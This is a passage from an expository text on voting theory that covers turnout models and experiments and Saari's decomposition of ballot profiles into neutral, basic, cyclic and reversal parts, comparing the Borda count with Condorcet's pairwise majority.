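Under Black's theorem, the winner is the median favourite of the people who vote, which may differ from the median of the whole electorate. Suppose there are 100 citizens at each of the five positions in the library example, with favourite budgets of 10, 20, 40, 70 and 90. If they all vote, 40 wins. Now suppose turnout is 40 per cent among those at 10 and 20, 60 per cent among those at 40, and 80 per cent among those at 70 and 90. Then 140 of the 300 voters want 40 or less and 160 want at least 70, so the median moves to 70.

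Some differences in turnout could improve the result. According to the formula, people vote when their stake is large compared with their cost, so abstention can give more weight to those who care most. Suppose 60 people would each gain 10 from a measure and 40 would each lose 30. If everyone votes, it passes, for a net loss of 600. If half the supporters and nine-tenths of the opponents vote, it fails by 36 votes to 30. But turnout accurately reflects how much people have at stake only if voting costs everyone about the same. Someone who would lose wages by going to the polls may stay at home despite having more at stake than a retired neighbour who votes.

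Ignorance also gives some groups more influence than others. Downs pointed out that most people earn their income from one or two sources but spend it on many things, so they follow policy more closely as producers than as consumers. A tariff might cost each of 50 million consumers 2 dollars a year and bring each of 1,000 producers 60,000 dollars, for an overall loss to the country of 40 million dollars. A consumer who learned about the tariff could save at most 2 dollars a year, and only by getting it repealed. Each producer has good reason to study the subject, lobby and pay for advertising. Because only a few people specialise in any one area, each can also expect to have some effect, unlike a single voter among millions.

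Rowley explains in his introduction to Tullock's papers that politicians who understand this concentrate benefits on identifiable minorities and spread the costs as invisibly as possible. The result resembles the overspending in the road-repair model, but no one has to trade votes to produce it, because the majority does not notice what it is paying.

One reply is that ignorant votes should cancel out. Suppose 1,000 informed voters support the better of two candidates and 9,000 others choose at random. The candidates' totals from the random votes will typically be within about 100 of each other, so the informed voters decide the result almost every time. This works only if the mistakes are independent. If 56 per cent of the uninformed vote for the worse candidate, that candidate wins by 5,040 to 4,960.

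Downs and Tullock gave reasons to expect voters' mistakes to lean in the same direction. Downs noted that people who want to persuade voters supply only the facts that help their own cause, so those who can afford to spread information have more influence than their single vote gives them. In "The Politics of Persuasion", Tullock divided the electorate into the ignorant, the casually informed and a very small well-informed group. He thought advertising worked mainly on the casually informed, and that jobs in the mass media attracted people who strongly wanted to influence elections. He also argued that lying is more rewarding in politics than in business, partly because the law does not punish campaign lies.

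Abstention might offset some of this damage. The economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in 1996 that when voters want the same thing but differ in what they know, the uninformed may do better to abstain even if voting is free. Their votes could otherwise overturn a decision by people who know more. This argument does not apply when the informed minority wants something different from everyone else, as the producers in the tariff example do.

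### Why so many people vote

About two-thirds of eligible Americans voted in the 2020 presidential election. If the calculation above described their motives, only a tiny fraction would have voted. Downs suggested that people might vote to keep democracy from collapsing, but one vote is no more likely to save democracy than to decide an election.

Tullock thought voting might cost very little. Usher reports Tullock's suggestion that people may take part in an election much as they support a local football team. In a later paper, "Some Further Thoughts on Voting", Tullock added that when the cost is this low, social pressure can be enough to get people to vote.

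In 1968 Riker and the political scientist Peter Ordeshook added a term, *D*, for the satisfaction of doing one's duty as a citizen. A person then votes if

*pB* + *D* > *C*

where *C* is the cost of voting. The obvious complaint is that this can explain anything. If someone votes, *D* must have been large enough, and if someone stays at home, it must have been too small. Looking back in *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting* (2006), Ordeshook acknowledged the question of whether they had made voting rational only by turning rationality into a tautology. He said that their original purpose had been to show that people respond logically to how close an election is, and admitted that their data on this were weak.

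The charge loses some force if one measures duty separately from turnout. Riker and Ordeshook did so with survey questions on whether citizens ought to vote. They then compared people with a similar sense of duty and asked whether those who expected a close result, or cared more about who won, were more likely to vote. Their model can therefore predict changes in turnout. It is much less useful for explaining why turnout is high in the first place, because *pB* is close to zero and *D* has to account for nearly all of it.

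A field experiment by Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer, published in 2008, supports both duty and Tullock's social pressure as reasons people vote. Before a 2006 primary election in Michigan, they sent letters to tens of thousands of households and none to a control group. Turnout was 29.7 per cent in the control group. A letter reminding people of their civic duty raised turnout by 1.8 percentage points. A letter that also listed whether they and their neighbours had voted in the past, and promised an update after the election, raised it by 8.1 points.

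Duty and social pressure also help explain how turnout can be high while ignorance is widespread. Neighbours can see whether someone went to vote, but not whether that person studied the candidates first.

The low value of a single vote also weakens the argument, often made by supporters of the larger parties, that a vote for a third candidate is wasted. Owen and Grofman reply that a vote for a major candidate has practically no chance of changing the result either, so people who vote for other reasons may as well choose the candidate they prefer. This makes sincere voting, which Black assumed, more plausible in mass elections than in small committees.

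### When other people stay at home

If everyone else decided that voting was pointless, one person could choose the government by voting. A voter's chance of deciding the election therefore depends on how many others vote, and we need to find a level of turnout at which nobody wants to switch between voting and abstaining.

Owen and Grofman calculate this equilibrium for an election in which everyone has the same cost *C* and the same benefit *B*. They treat the whole chance of a tie as the chance of deciding. With evenly divided voters, people keep voting until √(2/(π*N*)) has fallen to *C*/*B*, so the number who vote is

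*N* = 2*B*²/(π*C*²).

If the benefit is a thousand times the cost, about 640,000 people vote, however many are eligible. Counting only half the chance of a tie, as Usher does, reduces this to about 160,000. The number falls to around 10,000 if each voter favours one side with probability 0.51, and to around 200 if the probability is 0.6. Low turnout makes each vote more valuable, but not by enough to explain why more than 150 million Americans vote.

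The political scientists Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal studied the same problem as a game between two groups. In 1983 they found that when everyone knows everyone else's costs, some equilibria have high turnout even in a large electorate, because the two sides' turnouts can be so close that a tie is likely. In a 1985 paper they found that this balance breaks down when people know only their own costs. As the electorate grows, the only people who still vote are those for whom voting costs nothing or is a pleasure or duty.

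Myatt (2012) obtains higher turnout by assuming that voters are also unsure how popular each candidate is. Usher's example shows why this helps. With a benefit 500 times the cost and a result somewhere between 48 and 52 per cent, voting is worthwhile until about 6,250 people vote, which is most of a town of 10,000 but less than 1 per cent of a million. In Myatt's model, supporters of the apparent underdog are more likely to vote, which partly offsets the leader's advantage. A small group with intense preferences can also do better than a larger group with mild ones.

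Higher turnout can leave voters worse off. Suppose two neighbours want opposite things, each would gain 10 by winning, voting costs each of them 3, and a coin toss settles ties. If neither votes, each has an expected gain of 5. Voting raises a person's expected gain by 5, before subtracting the cost, whatever the other does, so both vote. The result is still a tie, and each now has an expected net gain of 2. A vote that turns a defeat into a tie helps one neighbour as much as it hurts the other, so the cost of casting it is a net loss to the pair.

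In *Costly Voting* (2004), the economist Tilman Börgers showed that the cost of voting can make compulsory voting harmful. If all citizens are equally likely to support either side and differ in their costs, everyone expects to be better off under voluntary voting, and even voluntary turnout is too high. Stefan Krasa and Mattias Polborn later showed that this conclusion depends on both sides being equally likely to attract support. When one side has more supporters, each of them can leave the voting to the others, so the larger side may lose too often. Fines or subsidies that raise turnout can then improve the result.

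### Levine and Palfrey's experiment

David Levine and Palfrey tested these predictions in the laboratory in 2007. They divided electorates of 3 to 51 people into two groups of unequal size. Each member earned 105 points if his or her group cast more votes, 5 if it cast fewer and 55 for a tie. Abstainers received a bonus, drawn at random for each person in each election from 0 to 55 points, which they gave up by voting. This bonus served as the cost of voting. The results included the following turnout rates, in per cent:

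| Size of the two groups | Smaller group: predicted | Smaller group: actual | Larger group: predicted | Larger group: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 54 | 53 | 64 | 59 |
| 3 and 6 | 41 | 44 | 37 | 40 |
| 9 and 18 | 27 | 38 | 23 | 28 |
| 17 and 34 | 21 | 33 | 17 | 27 |
| 25 and 26 | 24 | 39 | 24 | 36 |

As the theory predicts, turnout fell as the electorate grew and was higher when the groups were nearly equal. Members of the smaller group voted more often, except in the three-person elections, where the theory predicts the reverse. The larger group still usually won. With groups of 17 and 34, the larger one had two-thirds of the members and cast about 62 per cent of the votes on average.

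People in the larger electorates voted considerably more often than was best for them. Levine and Palfrey attribute this to mistakes. When most people would do best to abstain, more people can vote by mistake than can abstain by mistake, so errors raise turnout. The experiment shows that people respond to the chance of deciding the election when it is fairly large, but it does not show whether they notice the difference between one chance in a million and one in ten million.

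### How voting costs change who votes

Small changes in the effort of voting can affect turnout in real elections. In *A Precinct Too Far* (2020), the economist Enrico Cantoni compared similar homes on either side of precinct borders in nine towns and cities in Massachusetts and Minnesota. Residents on each side had to vote at different polling places. An extra quarter of a mile to the polling place reduced the number of ballots cast by 2 to 5 per cent. In the 2012 presidential election the effect was about the same everywhere, but in the other elections it was three times as large in areas with many minority residents. Cantoni estimated that removing the effect of distance would close 11 to 13 per cent of the gap in turnout between minority and other voters in those elections.

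Making voting easier does not always change who wins. Daniel Thompson and colleagues (2020) studied counties in California, Utah and Washington that began, at different times, to mail every voter a ballot. Turnout rose by about 2 percentage points, but neither party gained an advantage.

Compulsory voting raises turnout more, with mixed political results. Anthony Fowler (2013) compared Australian states, which introduced it in different years, and estimated that it raised turnout by 24 percentage points and the Labor Party's vote share by 7 to 10 points. Nonvoters evidently had different preferences from voters. In Austria, where states also changed their laws at different times, Mitchell Hoffman, Gianmarco León and María Lombardi (2017) found that weakly enforced fines raised turnout by about 10 points but had no detectable effect on election results or government spending. Survey data suggested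 that this was because the people whom the fines brought to the polls tended to have little interest in politics, no party loyalty and little information.

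## Saari's decomposition of a set of ballots

Abstention and ignorance affect which ballots people cast. But even if everyone votes sincerely and ranks all the candidates, the winner can depend on the method of counting. Saari (1999), in *Explaining All Three-Alternative Voting Outcomes*, gives an example with 114 voters:

| Ranking | ABC | ACB | CAB | CBA | BCA | BAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
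| Voters | 33 | 0 | 25 | 17 | 14 | 25 |

A beats both B and C by 58 to 56, so A is the Condorcet winner. B wins the Borda count with 128 points, against 116 for A and 98 for C. C wins under plurality with 42 first places, against 39 for B and 33 for A. Saari explains that the winners differ because any three-candidate profile is the sum of four parts, and different voting methods respond to different parts.

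### A profile as a point in six dimensions

Three candidates can be ranked in six ways, so any profile can be described by six numbers, which count the voters with each ranking. In the order of the table, the example is (33, 0, 25, 17, 14, 25). These numbers fix a point in a six-dimensional space, just as two numbers fix a point on a map. Adding two such points entry by entry amounts to merging two groups of voters.

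When two groups of voters merge, their tallies add up. If A gets 10 first places from one group and 20 from the other, A gets 30 from both together, and the same is true of Borda points and pairwise votes. Mathematicians call this property linearity, and Daugherty, Eustis and colleagues (2007) describe it in *Voting, the Symmetric Group, and Representation Theory* as one of the keys to Saari's approach. It lets us split a profile into parts, tally each part and add the results.

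The parts can contain negative numbers. The list (1, 0, 0, −1, 0, 0), for example, means one more voter with the ranking ABC and one fewer with CBA.

### The four parts

Saari builds every profile from multiples of these lists:

| Part | ABC | ACB | CAB | CBA | BCA | BAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Basic, for A | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Basic, for B | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
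| Basic, for C | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Cyclic | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Reversal, for A | 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Reversal, for B | −2 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Reversal, for C | 1 | −2 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 |

Saari calls the parts Kernel, Basic, Condorcet and Reversal. The three basic lists add up to zero, so any two determine the third, and the same is true of the three reversal lists. The parts therefore have one, two, one and two dimensions, for a total of six. They are also perpendicular, which means that if we multiply a list from one part by a list from another, entry by entry, the products add up to zero. For the basic list for A and the cyclic list, this gives 1 − 1 + 0 + 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. As a result, each profile splits into the four parts in only one way.

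To see which methods each part affects, suppose a candidate gets 1 point for each first place, *s* points for each second place and none for a third. Under plurality, *s* is 0. Under the Borda count, *s* is 1/2, which gives the usual scores of 2, 1 and 0, halved. Under antiplurality, *s* is 1, so each voter in effect votes against one candidate.

The neutral part has the same number of voters for every ranking, so it produces only ties.

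The basic part for A adds two voters who rank A first and removes two who rank A last. A gains two first places, while B and C lose one each. No candidate's number of second places changes, so every positional method gives A two more points and B and C one fewer each, whatever the value of *s*. In pairwise votes, A gains two votes from each rival and B and C stay level, so all the methods agree.

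The cyclic part adds one voter for each of ABC, BCA and CAB and removes one for each of the other three rankings. Every candidate gains and loses one first place, one second place and one third place, so no positional method is affected. But in pairwise votes A gains a vote from B, B gains one from C, and C gains one from A.

The reversal part for A adds one voter for each ranking with A first or last and removes two for each ranking with A in the middle. Each ranking changes by the same amount as its opposite, so the pairwise votes cancel. A gains two first places and loses four second places, which changes A's score by 2 − 4*s*. B's and C's scores each change by −1 + 2*s*. These changes are all zero only when *s* is 1/2, so the Borda count is the only positional method that the reversal part does not affect.

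| Method | Basic | Cyclic | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | yes | no | no |
| Pairwise majority votes, including agendas | yes | yes | no |
| Plurality and all other positional methods | yes | no | yes |
| Runoff between the top two under plurality | yes | yes | yes |

Saari (2008), in *Mathematics and Voting*, explains that he looked for groups of ballots that produce a complete tie under some methods but not under others. One is the three-voter cycle, which is half the neutral list plus half the cyclic list. It produces a tie under every positional method but not in pairwise votes. Another is a pair of voters with opposite rankings, such as ABC and CBA. Their ballots produce a tie in every pairwise vote and in the Borda count, but plurality gives A and C one vote each and B none.

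### Splitting the 114-voter profile

Because the three basic lists add up to zero, we can set the basic coefficient for C at zero, and likewise the reversal coefficient for C. Simple formulas then give the others:

- Neutral: the number of voters divided by 6, or 114/6 = 19.
- Basic: a candidate's Borda lead over C divided by 6. This is (116 − 98)/6 = 3 for A and (128 − 98)/6 = 5 for B.
- Cyclic: the number of voters with ABC, BCA or CAB, minus the number with the other three rankings, divided by 6. This is (72 − 42)/6 = 5.
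- Reversal: C's second places minus the candidate's own, divided by 6. C has 14 second places and A and B have 50 each, so the coefficient is −6 for both.

Multiplying the lists by these coefficients gives back the original profile:

| | ABC | ACB | CAB | CBA | BCA | BAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Basic | 3 | −2 | −5 | −3 | 2 | 5 |
| Cyclic | 5 | −5 | 5 | −5 | 5 | −5 |
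| Reversal | 6 | −12 | 6 | 6 | −12 | 6 |
| Total | 33 | 0 | 25 | 17 | 14 | 25 |

The next table shows how the results change as we add the parts one at a time:

| Parts included | A against B | B against C | A against C | Borda points (A, B, C) | First places (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 57 to 57 | 57 to 57 | 57 to 57 | 114, 114, 114 | 38, 38, 38 |
| Adding basic | 53 to 61 | 67 to 47 | 63 to 51 | 116, 128, 98 | 39, 45, 30 |
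| Adding cyclic | 58 to 56 | 72 to 42 | 58 to 56 | 116, 128, 98 | 39, 45, 30 |
| Adding reversal | 58 to 56 | 72 to 42 | 58 to 56 | 116, 128, 98 | 33, 39, 42 |

With only the neutral and basic parts, every method ranks B first, A second and C third, and B beats A by 61 to 53. The cyclic part then moves five votes from B to A, so A beats B by 58 to 56. It also moves five votes from A to C, but A still beats C. The reversal part doesn't change the pairwise votes, but it gives C twelve more first places, enough for C to win under plurality.

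Reversal coefficients of −6 for A and B are equivalent to +6 for C. These coefficients reflect how strongly C divides the voters, since 42 rank C first, 58 last and only 14 second. Plurality counts only first places, so it elects C, whom a majority rank last. In a runoff system, C and B would advance and B would win by 72 to 42.

The basic margins also add up, which pairwise margins generally do not. B leads A by 8 and A leads C by 12, so B leads C by 20. Saari calls this property additive transitivity. It lets us find the cyclic part from the pairwise results alone. Around the cycle, A leads B by 2, B leads C by 30 and C leads A by −2. The average of these margins, 10, is the cyclic part, and subtracting it from each leaves the basic margins of −8, 20 and −12.

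The pairwise result depends on how large the cyclic part is. If we keep this basic part and change only the cyclic coefficient, adding enough neutral voters to avoid negative numbers, we get:

| Cyclic coefficient | Pairwise majority result |
|---|---|
| Below −10 | Cycle: B beats A, A beats C, C beats B |
| Between −10 and 4 | B, A, C |
| Between 4 and 6 | A, B, C |
| Above 6 | Cycle: A beats B, B beats C, C beats A |

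The Borda ranking is B, A, C throughout. The example has a coefficient of 5, which is in the narrow range where a Condorcet winner exists but is not the Borda winner.

The Borda count can rank another candidate above the Condorcet winner, but it cannot rank the Condorcet winner last. A candidate's Borda total is the sum of its votes in the pairwise contests. A Condorcet winner gets more than half the votes in each contest, so its total is above average. Other positional methods do not guarantee that a Condorcet winner will avoid last place. In the example, the Condorcet winner A comes last under plurality, and no positional method elects A, because A gets 33 + 50*s* points and B gets 39 + 50*s* for any value of *s*.

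### What the parts mean for real ballots

A single ballot can contain several of these parts, so the parts are not separate groups of voters. For example, a ballot ranking A, B, C has a basic part of 1/3 for A and 1/6 for B, a cyclic part of 1/6, a reversal part of −1/6 for B and a neutral part of 1/6. Even a unanimous set of ballots therefore has a cyclic part. In pairwise votes, this ballot gives A a margin of one vote over both B and C. The basic part alone gives A a margin of 2/3 over B and 4/3 over C. The cyclic part adds 1/3 to the margin over B and subtracts 1/3 from the margin over C, which makes them equal.

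Klamler (2024), in *An Analysis of the Styrian Parliamentary Elections in 2015 and 2019*, applied the method to exit polls from an Austrian state. The 2019 poll provided 872 rankings of the Social Democrats, the conservative People's Party and the liberal party NEOS. NEOS was the Condorcet winner and won the Borda count, but the Social Democrats had more first places than NEOS, 325 to 309.

The reversal part explains the difference. It took about 47 first places from NEOS and gave about 9 to the Social Democrats and 37 to the People's Party. Without it, NEOS would have led the Social Democrats by about 356 to 316. The cyclic part changed each pairwise tally by fewer than four votes. In this case the Borda and Condorcet methods gave the same result, and only plurality differed.

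Because the parts affect different methods, they can also be used to construct examples. Grofman and E. Niou had suggested that voters cannot gain by tactical voting under plurality if the plurality winner is also the Condorcet winner. Saari found a counterexample by combining a tie between A and B in the basic part with small reversal and cyclic parts that favour A:

| Ranking | ABC | ACB | CAB | CBA | BCA | BAC |
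|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Six voters rank A first, five rank B first and four rank C first, and A beats each rival head-to-head by eight votes to seven. But if the two voters with the ranking CBA vote for B instead of C, B wins by seven votes to six.

### The representation cube

Saari represents the pairwise results as a point in a cube. The point's coordinates are A's margin over B, B's margin over C and C's margin over A, each as a share of all voters, so each lies between −1 and 1. The centre of the cube represents three ties.

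The cube can be drawn balanced on one corner, with the opposite corner directly above. The top corner is (1, 1, 1), where everyone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and the bottom corner is the opposite cycle, (−1, −1, −1). Voters with transitive rankings cannot produce either result. Each of the other six corners represents an electorate that unanimously supports one ranking. ABC, BCA and CAB are a third of the way down from the top, and ACB, CBA and BAC are a third of the way up from the bottom.

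The point for any profile is an average of these six corners, weighted by the number of voters with each ranking, so it cannot lie above the triangle that joins the three upper corners or below the one that joins the three lower corners. Slicing off the tips of the cube along these triangles leaves the shape that Saari calls the representation cube. The three-voter cycle, whose three margins are all 1/3, is at the centre of the upper triangle.

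A horizontal plane through the centre of the cube cuts it in a regular hexagon. On this plane, called the transitivity plane, the three margins add up to zero, so A's lead over C equals A's lead over B plus B's lead over C, as in the basic part. The basic part of a profile fixes a point on this plane, and the cyclic part moves the point straight up or down. The neutral and reversal parts do not affect the margins in votes, but the neutral part determines the number of voters and so the size of the margins as shares.

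Three more planes, one for each possible tie, pass through the centre and divide the solid into eight regions, six for rankings and two for cycles. These planes are tilted, so a vertical move can cross from one region into another. The 114-voter profile is at about (0.02, 0.26, −0.02), in the region for ABC. The point directly below it on the transitivity plane is (−0.07, 0.18, −0.11), in the region for BAC.

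The lower point also gives the Borda ranking. Saari compares finding this point to inflating a balloon around the profile's point until it first touches the plane.

Klamler used the cube to measure how close the Styrian parties came to a cycle. The Social Democrats beat the Communists with 51.6 per cent, and NEOS beat the Social Democrats with 52.6 per cent. The Communists had 49.6 per cent against NEOS, so there would have been a cycle if slightly more than 0.4 per cent of voters had switched from NEOS to the Communists. For a cycle among the Social Democrats, the People's Party and the right-wing Freedom Party, 36 per cent of voters would have had to switch.

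### The information that pairwise tallies lose

Pairwise tallies record how many voters prefer one candidate to another, but not which preferences belong to the same voter. Saari argues that the cyclic part has its effect because the tallies omit this information.

Imagine a "cyclic voter" who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Such a person could not fill in a ranked ballot, or even name a favourite, but could vote in each pair. All five of these electorates give A a two-to-one win over B, B the same win over C, and C the same win over A:

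| Electorate | First voter | Second voter | Third voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-voter cycle | ABC | BCA | CAB |
| Opposites and a cyclic voter | ABC | CBA | cyclic |
| Opposites and a cyclic voter | BCA | ACB | cyclic |
| Opposites and a cyclic voter | CAB | BAC | cyclic |
| Cyclic voters only | cyclic | cyclic | cyclic, in the opposite direction |

In the last four electorates, a cycle is a natural result because either two opposite voters cancel out and the cyclic voter decides, or two cyclic voters outvote a third. In the first electorate, Saari argues, the natural result is a tie, because each candidate is ranked first once, second once and third once. A method that uses only pairwise tallies must give the same result for all five. He concludes that pairwise voting, when applied to the cyclic part, in effect drops the assumption that voters have transitive preferences.

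The same ambiguity exists in the 114-voter example. Its pairwise totals could also come from 104 voters with transitive rankings and ten cyclic voters. The transitive voters prefer B to A by 56 to 48, B to C by 62 to 42 and A to C by 58 to 46, so B is their Condorcet winner. The cyclic voters all prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. When their votes are added, A beats B by 58 to 56, B beats C by 72 to 42 and A beats C by 58 to 56, as in the original profile, which makes A the Condorcet winner.

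The arithmetic proves that pairwise tallies cannot distinguish these electorates, but it does not by itself prove that A is the wrong winner when all 114 voters do have transitive rankings. Supporters of Condorcet's criterion reject that inference.

Saari applies the same reasoning to Arrow's theorem. Arrow's independence condition excludes the information that connects one pair of candidates with another. On profiles with no cyclic part, pairwise voting and the Borda count always give the same consistent ranking, so the Borda count satisfies independence there as well. But a profile has no cyclic part only if exactly as many voters hold ABC, BCA or CAB as hold the other three rankings, which is impossible with an odd number of voters. The result therefore helps locate the source of Arrow's problem but rarely removes it in practice.

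### How many rankings one profile can support

As *s* rises from 0 to 1, the 114-voter profile produces five different rankings:

| Points for second place | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Less than 1/12 | C, B, A |
| Exactly 1/12 | B and C tie, then A |
| Between 1/12 and 1/4 | B, C, A |
| Exactly 1/4 | B, then A and C tie |
| More than 1/4 | B, A, C |

A single set of ballots can produce seven different rankings of three candidates, depending on how many points a second place earns. In an example from Saari's 2008 article, three voters rank the candidates ABC, two rank them ACB, two rank them BCA and four rank them CBA. Saari built the example from one voter with the ranking CBA and five pairs of voters with opposite rankings. A wins under plurality with 5 first places to 4 for C and 2 for B. C wins the Borda count with 12 points to 11 for B and 10 for A, and B wins if everyone votes for two candidates.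 As the value of a second place rises from zero to that of a first place, the ballots produce four rankings without ties and three with a tie.

With three candidates, changing *s* can produce at most seven rankings, counting those with ties. We can plot the candidates' shares of the points in a triangle, with one corner for each candidate. Three tie lines cross at the centre and divide the triangle into six regions, one for each ranking without ties. As *s* changes, the result moves along a straight line. Unless it passes through the centre or runs along a tie line, it can cross each tie line only once, so it passes through at most four regions and three ties.

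Saari, in *Millions of Election Outcomes from a Single Profile*, worked out which sets of rankings a single profile can produce. With *n* candidates, the maximum number of rankings without ties is

(*n* − 1)(*n* − 1)!

For ten candidates this is 9 × 362,880 = 3,265,920, or nine-tenths of all possible rankings without ties. Saari says in his 1999 paper that a single profile with ten candidates can generate over 84 million rankings, a figure that must include ties.

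The same geometry gives the number of tied rankings. A ranking with ties divides the candidates into groups, and we can treat each group as a single candidate. If there are *k* groups, one profile can support at most (*k* − 1)(*k* − 1)! orders of them. Ten candidates can form nine groups, for example, by having one tied pair, and there are 45 possible pairs. Each allows up to 8 × 8! = 322,560 rankings, which makes about 14.5 million. Adding up all the ways of forming between two and nine groups gives:

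| Candidates | Possible rankings without ties | Most that one profile can support | Most rankings with ties that one profile can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 24 | 18 | 31 |
| 5 | 120 | 96 | 295 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 3,265,920 | 84,807,121 |

Saari's figure of over 84 million therefore matches the number of rankings with at least one tie. Adding the rankings without ties brings the total for ten candidates to about 88 million. Almost all of these require very particular scores for each place, so the 3.3 million rankings without ties are a better measure of how much the choice of method can matter.

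These are maximums, and most profiles support far fewer rankings. Saari and M. Tataru calculated the probability of each number of rankings in a large three-candidate election where all six rankings are equally likely. The probability is 31 per cent for one ranking, 44 per cent for three, 19 per cent for five and 6 per cent for seven. The choice of positional method can therefore change the ranking in 69 per cent of such elections. But their assumption, like impartial culture, describes an electorate that is almost evenly balanced between the candidates. If one candidate is clearly more popular, the basic part is larger and the other parts are less likely to change the result.

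### Four or more candidates

In *Explaining Positional Voting Paradoxes II*, Saari (1997) extended his account of positional methods to any number of candidates. He did the same for pairwise votes in *Mathematical structure of voting paradoxes* (Saari, 2000). Each possible ranking needs its own dimension, so *n* candidates need *n*! dimensions, which is 24 for four candidates and 120 for five.

Daugherty and colleagues arrived at Saari's results through algebra, by studying what happens when the candidates exchange names. With three candidates, renaming A as B, B as C and C as A leaves the cyclic part unchanged. A method that treats all the candidates alike must then give them equal scores, so no positional method can respond to the cyclic part. Their approach leads to the following count of dimensions:

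| What the part affects | Three candidates | Four candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (neutral) | 1 | 1 |
| Pairwise votes and all positional methods (basic) | 2 | 3 |
| Pairwise votes only (cyclic) | 1 | 3 |
| Positional methods other than Borda (reversal, with three candidates) | 2 | 6 |
| Neither pairwise votes nor positional methods applied to all the candidates | 0 | 11 |
| Total | 6 | 24 |

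Some of the eleven extra dimensions affect the result when a candidate withdraws. Suppose four voters rank the candidates ABCD, DCBA, BADC and CDAB. Every candidate appears once in each place, and each ranking is paired with its reverse, so all positional methods and pairwise votes produce ties. If D withdraws, the rankings become ABC, CBA, BAC and CAB. C now wins under plurality with two first places, but comes last if everyone votes for two candidates. The Borda count still gives a three-way tie.

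Larger cycles affect the Borda count too. Suppose instead that the first voter's ranking is ABCD, and that each later voter moves the previous voter's first choice to last place, which gives BCDA, CDAB and DABC. In pairwise votes A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each by three to one. Every positional method gives a four-way tie. If D withdraws, two voters rank A, B, C, one ranks B, C, A and one ranks C, A, B. The Borda count then gives A 5 points, B 4 and C 3. Saari shows that cycles of this kind are the only source of inconsistency between Borda rankings of different sets of candidates.

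Plurality can be far less consistent. Saari gives an example in which a university department has to choose one of four candidates for a job:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, C, D, B |
| 6 | A, D, C, B |
| 3 | B, C, D, A |
| 5 | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, B, D, A |
| 5 | C, D, B, A |
| 2 | D, B, C, A |
| 4 | D, C, B, A |

A wins under plurality with 9 votes, against 8 for B, 7 for C and 6 for D. But if C takes another job, D gets 11 votes, B gets 10 and A still has 9, so the order of the remaining three reverses. The order also reverses if any other candidate withdraws, or if any two do. Saari proved that for any choice of rankings, one for each group of two or more candidates, some set of ballots produces all of them under plurality. The Borda count rules out many of these combinations. In the department's case, it ranks the four candidates D, C, B, A before anyone withdraws.

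With four candidates, the cube of pairwise results has six dimensions, one for each pair, and 64 corners. Only 24 corners correspond to rankings. Klamler notes that the other 40 are inconsistent, compared with two of the eight corners for three candidates. With six candidates, about 98 per cent of the corners are inconsistent. These shares are not the probabilities of a cycle, because voters' rankings are not spread evenly over the corners.

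## Whether the cyclic part should count: Borda against pairwise majority

It is a theorem that the Borda count and pairwise majority voting can rank three candidates differently only because pairwise votes respond to the cyclic part of a profile. Saari concludes that the Borda result is right whenever the two methods disagree, but this conclusion also depends on what one thinks an election should measure, and supporters of Condorcet's criterion reject it.

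### Saari's premises

Saari begins with two candidates. If Sally has 45 supporters and Bill has 40, we can match each of Bill's supporters with one of Sally's. Every match is a tie, so the five people left over decide the election. With three candidates, he extends the idea in four steps:

1. Equal numbers of voters with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB are a tie, because each candidate is first, second and third equally often.
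2. Two voters with opposite rankings, such as ABC and CBA, are also a tie.
3. Adding or removing voters who tie should not change the result.
4. If only the basic part of a profile is left, the winner should be the candidate whom all the methods elect.

These premises imply the Borda count. Cancelling opposite rankings eliminates the reversal part, cancelling balanced cycles eliminates the cyclic part, and every method ranks the remaining basic part as the Borda count does. Nobody disputes this derivation. Pairwise voting already ignores opposite rankings, so Condorcet's supporters disagree only about whether balanced cycles should cancel.

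Condorcet's own example against positional methods shows what is at stake. It has 81 voters:

| Ranking | ABC | ACB | CAB | CBA | BCA | BAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All voters | 30 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 29 |
| After removing balanced cycles | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |

A is the Condorcet winner, beating B by 41 to 40 and C by 60 to 21. But B wins the Borda count with 109 points to A's 101, and no positional method makes A the sole winner. Condorcet saw this as a fault in positional methods, while Saari faults pairwise majority instead. The profile contains ten copies of the cycle ABC, BCA, CAB and one copy of the reverse cycle. Without those 33 voters, B beats A by 28 to 20, so A's pairwise victory over B depends on voters whose preferences, on Saari's premises, should cancel out to a tie.

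Condorcet's supporters can reply that the 33 voters prefer A to B by 21 to 12, so they are not tied between the two. One can agree that a balanced cycle on its own gives no candidate an advantage and still let it count in a close contest between two of them.

The premise that tied groups make no difference has support from outside the Borda debate. The mathematician Peyton Young proposed a condition called consistency, which requires that an alternative that comes top in each of several separate groups also come top when they vote together. Electing the Condorcet winner violates it here, because B wins among the 48 voters, ties for the top among the other 33 and loses in the combined electorate. But consistency is demanding. Maskin (2024) explains in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* that Young proved that any rule that meets it for every profile, and treats voters and candidates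 equally, must give points for each place on the ballot. Accepting consistency therefore already rules out Condorcet's approach.

### When a majority's first choice loses

Suppose 51 voters rank A, B, C and 49 rank B, C, A. A majority puts A first, but the Borda totals are 149 for B, 102 for A and 49 for C.

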